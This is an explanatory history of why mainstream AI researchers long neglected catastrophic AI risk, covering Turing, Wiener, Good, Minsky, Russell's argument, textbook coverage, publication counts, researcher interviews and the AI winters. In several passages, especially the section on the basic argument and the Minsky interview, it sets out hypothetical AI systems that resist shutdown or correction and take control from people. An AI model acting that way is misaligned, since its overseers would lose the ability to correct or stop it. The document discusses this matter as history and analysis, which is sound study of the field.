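# Why mainstream AI researchers long avoided discussing catastrophic AI risk

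## What is catastrophic AI risk, and what did the founders of AI say about it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, raised it on BBC radio in 1951. Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, all pioneers of computing or AI, raised it again over the next two decades.

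For a long time, most mainstream AI researchers did not address catastrophic AI risk. Mainstream here means people who publish in the field's main conferences and journals and hold posts in its leading departments and laboratories. They left the subject to novelists, futurists and a few outsiders. The usual explanations are that they remembered the AI winters, when funding and confidence in the field fell sharply after unmet promises, that the subject sounded like science fiction, that they feared a backlash, and that they sincerely believed the danger was remote.

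A few terms recur in the debate. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is the very fast improvement that Good predicted would follow if machines could design better machines. AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control.

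### The basic argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has given a compact modern version. As Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), lays it out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI.
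2. The objective is incomplete. People care about a great many things, and nobody knows how to write them all down correctly.
3. A capable enough machine finds plans that its designers did not foresee. Some of the plans that score best sacrifice things the objective leaves out.
4. A machine that someone has switched off cannot complete its objective. Staying on is therefore useful for almost any objective, as a means to it.
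5. So the machine has a reason to resist correction, and if it is more capable than the people trying to correct it, it may succeed.

These steps don't require malice, consciousness or a will to live. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook, has objected that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that self-preservation arises as a subgoal of whatever objective people do build in, as step 4 describes. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily work out the right goals for itself. For example, a self-driving car does not start refusing to go to certain addresses as it becomes a better driver.

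The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal and yet fail to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell grants that the machine might understand this, but argues that it would act the same way because its objective gives the harm no weight.

The argument depends on two conditions, though. First, the machine must be able to represent its own shutdown and act to prevent it, or Step 4 doesn't apply. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, pursues a fixed objective but has never resisted being switched off, because its model of the world includes only the Go board. Second, the machine must have a fixed objective, which Russell considers bad engineering and wants to replace. Someone can accept all five steps and still think that the right kind of machine would be safe, or that the dangerous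 kind is centuries away. The argument includes no timeline and doesn't require an intelligence explosion, although an explosion would leave people much less time to notice a mistake.

### What the founders said, and how seriously they meant it

Turing gave two radio talks on the subject in 1951. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", on 15 May, he asked where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than humans do. He suggested that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". He went further in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that machine thinking, once started, would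 soon outstrip human powers, and that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage, therefore, people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

His colleagues took a different position in public. The May talk was part of a series in which five British computing pioneers described their work. Jones (2004) reviewed the surviving transcripts in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* and found that the speakers other than Turing repeatedly reassured listeners that the work was not leading to the "electronic brains" of the newspapers. Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, said that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". These reassurances were about whether machines think and hardly addressed whether they might be dangerous.

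Scholars disagree about how far Turing was joking. On one reading, published by Oxford University Press (2018), he was satirising both the dystopian and the utopian view of machine intelligence. He had, after all, told the press that a sonnet by a machine would be "better appreciated by another machine". Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's writings, called the talk of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". But Turing returned to the underlying idea in a 1948 report and in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", both of which discuss people's unwillingness to admit that anything could rival them. He called the 1950 version the "heads in the sand" objection, in which people find the prospect of thinking machines so awful that they prefer to believe it impossible. Turing thought intellectuals were especially prone to it because they value the power of thought most. He was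 most likely joking about a possibility he considered real, though he showed no alarm and proposed no research on how to keep control.

Wiener was alarmed. A mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the comfortable belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

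Wiener's argument then depends on speed. People steer by feedback. They act, see what happens and adjust. A machine that works much faster than its operators can finish doing damage before they understand it, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His examples included the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it nearly drowns him, and a bottle factory that maximises output until unsold bottles bankrupt the owner. His most serious example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear war. Its designers would have to train it on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice national survival. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

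That is step 2 of the modern argument, almost word for word. Wiener leaves out step 4, in which the machines resist being switched off. In his account, the operators try to switch them off too late. He came closer to step 4 in a passage on slavery, where he observed that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

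Wiener sincerely saw it as a moral duty to warn the public about the new machines. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he wrote in his autobiography that he had resolved to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about their dangers. Friends working on chess programs expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years, but Wiener declined to make any such prediction himself.

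Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine would design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He wrote that this might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

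Good (1965) turned the idea into a short deduction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The deduction supports continued improvement better than it supports an intelligence explosion. Progress could slow down if each generation of machines were much harder to design than the last, and Good's premises do not exclude that.

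Good meant the paper as a case for building the machine, and he opened it by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a 2013 book, quotes another passage, in which Good expected such machines to create social problems, perhaps to solve them too, and to be feared, respected and possibly loved. Good conceded that this might sound fanciful, but to him it seemed "very real and urgent". Barrat also found that Good later changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award in 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Good had also noticed, in the 1965 paper, the silence that later writers would try to explain. He found it curious that the point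 "is made so seldom outside of science fiction".

The evidence for Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, is weaker because it comes through a journalist. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, which would then educate itself to genius level within months. Minsky said a computer able to design a better computer would start a spiral, and "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control". When Darrach asked why nobody could just unplug it, Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's defence or economy is like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians were only about three years behind. Once computers had control, he said, people might never get it back: "If we're lucky, they might decide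 to keep us as pets." He said he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon, which paid for most of the research.

It is hard to tell how much of this Minsky would have endorsed, because Darrach wrote for effect and got Turing's first name wrong. But the remarks about dependence and military rivalry form a coherent argument that explains why people might not use an off switch even when they have one. Darrach also reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted the control problem solved before computers took charge of anything essential. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell later defended the founders in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), writing that to their knowledge none of the four had ever asserted that superintelligent AI was imminent. That fits Turing and Wiener, but if Darrach's quotations are accurate, Minsky predicted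 that a machine would reach human-level intelligence in three to eight years and become incalculably powerful within a few more months.

### Four meanings of "avoiding the subject"

A researcher who never mentions catastrophic risk may never have thought about it. Darrach complained in 1970 of men in AI who focus on small problems in circuitry and "never once look up from their work". Another researcher may have thought about it and decided the risk isn't real. A report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, said superhuman robots were probably impossible. A third may think the subject premature, as Andrew Ng, a leading figure in machine learning, did when he compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others may believe the danger is real but keep quiet because they expect to lose funding, a promotion or their colleagues' respect if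 they speak.

Only that last case is a taboo in the strict sense, a subject people avoid because raising it would damage their reputation, whatever they privately believe. All four could explain a lack of published work, so other evidence has to distinguish them. If people had never considered the matter, they should engage with it at least briefly when asked. Sincere sceptics should give the same answer in an anonymous survey as in public, and people who found the subject premature should speak up as machines improve. Under a taboo, private and public opinions differ, and people talk more freely once they have tenure, are famous or have retired.

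That kind of evidence is scarce almost by definition. Good never read his 1998 note aloud at the award ceremony, and it reached the public only because Barrat went looking. But this doesn't prove there was a taboo, because Good was in his eighties, had little to lose, and had discussed extermination in print four decades earlier.

The categories also overlap. If senior people keep quiet to protect their careers, their students may never think about the question. Self-interest can shape what people believe as well as what they say, which was Turing's point about heads in the sand. Russell suspects something similar behind the AI100 statement. He found it odd for AI researchers to defend their field by saying that it would never reach its goal, and attributed this mainly to tribalism, an instinct to defend the group against perceived attacks. His suspicion is hard to test, because researchers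 who have convinced themselves of a convenient belief will also express it in private.

### Chronology, 1951–2026

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists most of the events between 1993 and 2023. Good's paper is dated 1965 but formally appeared in 1966, according to the same timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing's two BBC talks |
| 1959 | Good's lecture on perceptrons |
| May 1960 | Wiener's article in *Science* |
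| 1965 | Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine |
| 1970 | Darrach's interview with Minsky in *Life* |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge's essay on the "technological singularity" |
| July 2000 | Founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* |
| 2008–2009 | Panel on long-term AI futures of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) |
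| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter on AI |
| 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| 2017 | Asilomar conference and AI principles |
| Late 2022 | Release of ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Open letter calling for a pause; first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park (November) |
| May 2024 | AI summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | AI summit in Paris |
| February 2026 | AI summit in New Delhi |

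## How silent was the field between the 1970s and 2013?

Mainstream AI researchers wrote very little about catastrophic risk in the four decades after Minsky's 1970 interview. In 1994, two of them asked at the field's main American conference how to stop a program from doing harm while it follows orders. From 1995 on, the standard textbook raised the possibility of a bad outcome, and its third edition devoted three and a half pages to the risk that AI could end the human race. Research on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves was much rarer.

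### Scattered warnings

The surviving discussion of AI risk from the 1970s and 1980s is mostly in books and magazines. According to Timelines Wiki, the MIT computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the problem of controlling smarter-than-human machines in Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979). Fredkin saw that the machines' goals would have to match people's. In 1987 the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop called for a "theory and practice of machine ethics" in AAAI's *AI Magazine*, arguing that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level machines within fifty years in *Mind Children* (1988), but he welcomed them as humanity's offspring.

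Several of these writers took their vocabulary from the novelist Isaac Asimov. His three laws of robotics, from 1942, forbid a robot to injure people, then require it to obey them, then let it protect itself. Clarke (1993) discussed what the laws implied for information technology in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, which ran over two issues of the professional magazine *IEEE Computer*.

### Weld and Etzioni's call to arms

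The most technical attempt of the period also started from Asimov. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), Weld and Etzioni of the University of Washington asked how to make a program obey something like the first law. Their examples were mundane. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

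Their method applied to planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint:

- **Dont-disturb** constraints protect a condition throughout the plan. If W₀ is the starting state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when every instance of C that is true in W₀ is still true in every Wⱼ. These constraints override the user's orders.
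- **Restore** constraints require only that the condition hold again at the end, so the agent may make a mess if it tidies up. The user's goal overrides them.

For example, a constraint might require that every file either exist or have a backup on tape. Before adding the deletion of a file called paper.tex to its plan, the planner checks each effect of the action against each constraint and finds that the deletion would break this one because the file has no backup. It can then add a step that copies the file to tape first, or look for another way to free up space. The check takes little computation, which mattered to Weld and Etzioni because proving in general that an action is harmless was intractable.

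The method works only if the agent knows the starting state completely, nothing else changes the world, and every action works as intended. Someone must also write down every condition worth protecting, which is the difficulty in step 2 of Russell's argument. Weld and Etzioni asked whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm, and wrote that their work raised more questions than it answered.

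Weld and Etzioni's paper is only partly a warning about catastrophic risk. It deals with machines that do damage by following orders, and they thought the problem would become more pressing as machines grew more powerful and autonomous. But their agent doesn't learn, isn't smarter than its users and never resists correction. The danger they named was that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless researchers could make them safe.

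Pynadath and Tambe answered the call to arms seven years later with *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001), which they subtitled a response to it and presented at a workshop on software agents. At least some colleagues therefore remembered the original paper, but many more responses don't seem to have followed. The US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation had helped fund the original work, though probably as research on planning.

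### The last pages of the textbook

Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that David Lodge's novel *Small World* prompted him to take up the larger question. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of famous critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The question confuses the critics, who care more about winning the argument. Russell thought the leading figures in AI should be asked a similar question. Their goal had always been human-level or superhuman AI, but he saw "little or no consideration" of what would happen if they reached it.

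Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig titled the final section of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell has described it as pointing to possible good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion. The second edition (2003) listed six risks of developing AI, the last of which was that success might mean the end of the human race.

The third edition, of 2010, went much further. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes it at length. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute, and "Friendly AI" is the term its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky used for AI that stays favourable to people.) Russell and Norvig gave lost jobs, excess leisure and three other risks a paragraph or two each, and human extinction three and a half pages. They described three ways in which an AI system might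 be more dangerous than ordinary software:

1. It may misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system, for example, might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
2. Its designers may give it the wrong objective. A machine told to minimise human suffering might find that people always manage to suffer, and conclude that it should end the human race as soon as possible.
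3. It may learn its way into behaviour nobody intended. Russell and Norvig considered this the most serious case and the only one unique to AI, and they quoted Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine to explain it.

They also repeated Minsky's suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself bigger computers. They concluded that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

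By MIRI's figures, 1,200 universities used the textbook in 2013, and it was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science. A large share of the students entering AI around 2010 must have owned a book that warned of human extinction. It is unclear how many read the warning, since it came in chapter 26, after the philosophy of mind. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a short earlier passage, in chapter 1, that calls guaranteeing Friendly AI "a concern" and refers readers to chapter 26.

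The LessWrong post *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem* (2020) points out that the third edition mostly surveyed what Good, Yudkowsky and others had said, whereas the fourth raised the problem of machines' objectives in the introduction, in Russell and Norvig's own voice. This slightly overstates the contrast, given the moral about safeguards, but it fits what Russell says of himself. He writes that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By his account, he became convinced in 2013 that the subject belonged in the mainstream. That year he organised a panel on the impacts of AI at IJCAI, one of the field's largest international conferences. In November he tried out his ideas on a general audience for the first time, speaking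 to mostly retired non-scientists in a London art gallery.

By his own account, Russell, the most prominent insider to raise the question, was undecided about it for almost two decades, so he gave much less warning than later retellings tend to suggest. The magazine Air Mail, for example, wrote in August 2026 that he had been warning about the technology since the 1990s and that "No one much listened."

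### Chalmers on academic resistance

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, noticed the gap from outside the field. He wrote *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) to give the idea of an intelligence explosion a proper philosophical analysis, after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York.

He used "AI" for machines of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he put as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. He relied on Good's deduction for the step from AI+ to AI++.

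Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He still listed "an end to the human race" among the potential dangers, and argued that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion would make it worth thinking about how to influence the outcome.

Chalmers wrote that one would expect philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to take a great interest in the singularity, but that "in practice, this has not been the case." He said that Good's article was largely unappreciated when it appeared, and that the later discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He suggested that the idea's highly speculative flavour might explain the academic resistance, which he called a shame.

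That "perhaps" matters because Chalmers offered no evidence for his explanation and hadn't surveyed anyone. His list of exceptions is more useful. He named Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Moravec. Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers credited the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with a 1985 argument that machines designing faster processors would speed up their own progress. This is a short list for a quarter of a century, and only Moravec and Solomonoff were plainly AI researchers.

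Philosophers and others did respond once someone of Chalmers's standing had written on the subject. In his follow-up, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers thanked the contributors to a symposium on the original paper for their 26 pieces. But the original had appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, where AI researchers don't usually publish.

### What the publication counts can measure

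Counting papers ought to be a better test than collecting examples. The difficulty is deciding what to count.

For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three academic databases for work published from 1985 to 2019. Their plots of yearly totals by topic show that papers on AI ethics rose steadily from 2003 and much faster from 2010, while there were hardly any papers on AI policy until 2018. Across AI safety as a whole, they found a significant increase from 2015.

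The search terms behind these curves make them a poor measure of interest in catastrophic risk. The general query was just "AI safety" or "safe AI". Other queries looked for explainable and interpretable AI, fairness, privacy and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a classifier. The most relevant phrases were "friendly AI", "superintelligence" together with "risk", and "existential risk" together with "AI". All three were in the ethics query alongside "machine ethics" and "good AI", so the rise in ethics papers from 2003 could come from almost any of these terms. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers than any other journal, with 249, which suggests that much of the total is about making ordinary software easier to interpret.

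The count also omits relevant work. Juric and colleagues refined their queries until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant, which keeps out irrelevant papers but doesn't find relevant ones that used other words. Good wrote of "ultraintelligent machines" and Weld and Etzioni of "harm", so a search for today's vocabulary will tend to undercount earlier work. Blogs, where much of the discussion took place, are largely missing too.

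Using a broader search, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found that growth began at a similar time, in 2016. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, they combined terms for AI and machine learning with any word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with terms for stages in a system's life. They started from 2,783 papers, kept 383 after reading them, and sorted these by the type of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", whose leading examples concern machines that accept correction and machines that can rewrite their own code. So loss of control was a minor topic in peer-reviewed safety research even after the growth had begun. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh welcome this breadth, arguing that equating safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who work on safety for other reasons.

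Yearly publication counts exist for a related subject, the safety of AI in self-driving vehicles. *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found no papers from 1991 to 2002, one a year from 2003 to 2005, five in 2012 and none in 2013. Funding agencies are unlikely to see self-driving cars as science fiction, and a crash is an obvious danger. If AI researchers published almost nothing even on this subject, a general habit of leaving safety until the technology worked may partly explain why they didn't publish on extinction.

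Major machine-learning conferences published few AI safety papers as late as 2019, six years after this period ended. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used an automated classifier to find 2,328 safety papers at these conferences, and reports that the yearly number rose more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2026. Even if all of them had appeared in 2026, the 2019 count would have been at most 23.

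### What researchers said when someone asked

Researchers' silence in print doesn't show what they thought about AI risk. Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user who went by XiXiDu, emailed AI researchers and other academics to ask for their views. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, LessWrong's page about the project, reproduces his letter. In it, Kruel said he was not a journalist and had no academic affiliation, was conducting an informal interview for a community blog, and wanted permission to publish their answers.

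AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, counts 37 participants in *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), all of them experts. It classified the 27 whose predictions about human-level AI were detailed enough to use. Ten researched AGI specifically, 13 were other AI researchers, one was a futurist and three were none of these.

Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", which he defined as human-level AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved to be safe. The question assumes that the dangerous kind of machine already exists, which should push the answers up. Most respondents still found extinction implausible. From the abridged answers that AI Impacts reproduces:

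| Respondent | Answer on human extinction |
|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Zero; "The whole idea is ludicrous" |
| Tim Finin | 0.001 |
| Paul Cohen | Near zero |
| Brandon Rohrer | Below 1% |
| Peter Gacs | Near 1% |
| J. Storrs Hall | Unlikely but not inconceivable, probably through a military doomsday device |
| Pei Wang | Not a matter to which probability sensibly applies |
| Michael Dyer | Loss of human dominance certain; survival only if "our robot masters" keep some people around |

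Dyer's answer is startling compared with the others, and he gave it to a stranger for publication. Among the 20 respondents who gave full numerical forecasts, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035, so the sceptics weren't all assuming it was centuries off.

The sample can't represent the field. Kruel chose whom to write to, people who thought the topic silly could ignore him, and AGI researchers, who tend to expect faster progress, are heavily over-represented. AI Impacts calls its selection of answers arbitrary. Respondents knew their names would appear, so anyone privately worried had the usual reasons to be careful. Still, dozens of academics were willing to discuss extinction with an unknown blogger, and most disagreed that it was likely.

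### Krueger's account of Montreal, 2013–2015

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, has campaigned for years to have extinction risk taken seriously. He was already worried about AI in 2013, when he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in the laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. In a 2026 account, Krueger recalled expecting that the experts would either have good reasons not to worry, look forward to AI replacing humanity, or not have really thought about it. When he raised the subject with them, he found that they hadn't thought about it, except for a few who welcomed replacement.

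Krueger kept a low profile at first, partly because he wasn't sure how people would react. He remembers the subject first coming up over drinks, when a labmate asked the table what would happen once there was superhuman AI. Krueger answered that he thought it would "eat the earth", and that after that it was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He recalls that they seemed surprised both by his view and that he had one at all.

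The argument became serious after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. By Krueger's account, Bengio thought people who worried had read too much science fiction. Bengio went on Canadian radio to play down the danger, then sent the broadcast to the laboratory's mailing list with an article criticising an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with such risks. Krueger replied that he agreed "more with the alarmists", and referred his colleagues to Kruel's interviews. The thread ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers Bengio arguing in person around that time that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. He also remembers mockery and accusations of fear-mongering from nearly everyone he talked to over the following years.

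This is one man's memory of one laboratory, written more than a decade later, and he thinks events have proved him right. He admits that he doesn't remember the conversation over drinks very well. The email thread is better evidence, because he reproduces his first message in full. In it he wrote that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field", so he evidently didn't think the subject was unmentionable. The professor was also willing to discuss it with a master's student, and replied 11 times.

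### Is "silence" the right word?

There was almost no research on catastrophic AI risk between the 1970s and 2013. Of these examples from before 2000, Weld and Etzioni's planner comes closest to technical work on control, and it was built to protect files. But AI researchers could still read or hear about the risk. Besides the textbook, there was an AAAI symposium on machine ethics in 2005, the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 and Russell's panel at IJCAI.

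The word also suggests that people kept what they knew to themselves, and there is little sign of that before 2013. Krueger's labmates mostly hadn't considered the question, Kruel's respondents answered it and mostly said no, and Russell hadn't made up his mind. "Neglect" fits these cases better. But people who were worried and stayed quiet would have left hardly any record, and Krueger was one of them in his first months at Montreal.

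## How did the AI winters make bold claims costly?

The AI winters made researchers wary of predicting human-level AI, because they had seen sponsors lose patience with a field that promised too much. Warnings about catastrophic risk usually include such a prediction, so the winters may have discouraged those warnings too. Many researchers have attested to the first effect, but there is little evidence for the second, and some evidence against it.

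### Promises and cuts, 1957–1973

Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, made some of the best-known early forecasts. In 1957 he said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that the lines around this forecast are more modest. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage only determines which jobs are worth automating. Simon's claim about what machines would be technically able to do was as bold as it sounds, and he repeated it. The Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), by the historian of computing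 Thomas Haigh, quotes another 1960 forecast in which Simon expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade.

Forecasts like these were useful at the time. Early AI needed expensive computers and produced almost nothing that companies would buy, so in Haigh's view the field depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. The most important sponsor was ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which reportedly spent more on AI than all other sponsors in the world combined. MIT and Stanford received most of this money without having to compete formally for it or promise specific results.

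Machine translation lost its funding first. The US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a scientific committee, ALPAC, to review progress. In 1966 it reported that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text, and that there was no prospect of one soon. According to Russell and Norvig, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

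Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, to assess the field of AI. He consulted dozens of people, including Good, Minsky and John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, but called his 1973 report, *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, a "highly personal view". He supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed funding the ambitious attempt to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. Any worry about superintelligence would have to come from that part of the field. According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

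Politics contributed to the funding cuts, as did disappointment. Haigh writes that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress worried during the Vietnam era that the military had too much power over university research, and in 1973 it barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military use. That law would have hurt the AI laboratories even if their founders had promised less.

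### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh argues that the first AI winter, which popular accounts date from 1974 to 1980, never happened. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes".

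Haigh argues that the period is remembered as a winter because an unrepresentative group of researchers told its history. The slowdown in ARPA funding hurt a few prominent laboratories most, and it was their researchers and graduates who gave keynote lectures and wrote memoirs. Most other AI researchers had never had large ARPA contracts to lose.

SIGART's membership figures rule out a general loss of interest in AI but not a general shortage of grants, since joining a society costs little. The elite laboratories also matter out of proportion to their size in explaining why the field kept quiet about risk, because their members influenced how the rest of the field talked. Haigh found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, written by eight people who all had degrees from MIT or Stanford.

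Researchers became more careful about forecasts. Muehlhauser found that few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. One collection of published forecasts has only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The contractors who compiled it were working with MIRI and may have missed others. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Embarrassment over failed predictions was probably enough to make researchers cautious, even where nobody lost a grant.

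### "The Dark Ages of AI"

By 1984 money was pouring into AI again. The new boom rested on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one of them, XCON, to work out the parts needed for each customer's order. Haigh's later Communications of the ACM column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, reports DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan had announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and DARPA (formerly ARPA) launched its own Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.

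At AAAI's 1984 conference, Drew McDermott chaired a panel on what would happen if the AI boom collapsed. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI*. McDermott described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been around for more than about four years, and sketched a worst case five years ahead. In this scenario, DARPA's self-driving vehicles fail to roll, the Japanese government gets out of computing, every start-up fails, a backlash cuts off funding for the whole field, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He thought it unlikely, but wanted researchers to make sure it didn't happen by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

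Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the audience that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had said he was promising too much. Schank had answered that the problems were fun and that he thought he could do them in ten years. "It's been ten years," he said. "I haven't done them." He now thought that even fifty years might not be enough.

Schank also explained how he expected exaggeration to hurt AI research. He thought the press was irrelevant, but he was scared because large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who, in many cases, had only read a book about AI. When those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the government would turn against AI research in general. On this account, careful researchers would suffer for other people's exaggerations, so everyone had a reason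 to disapprove of boasting by anyone.

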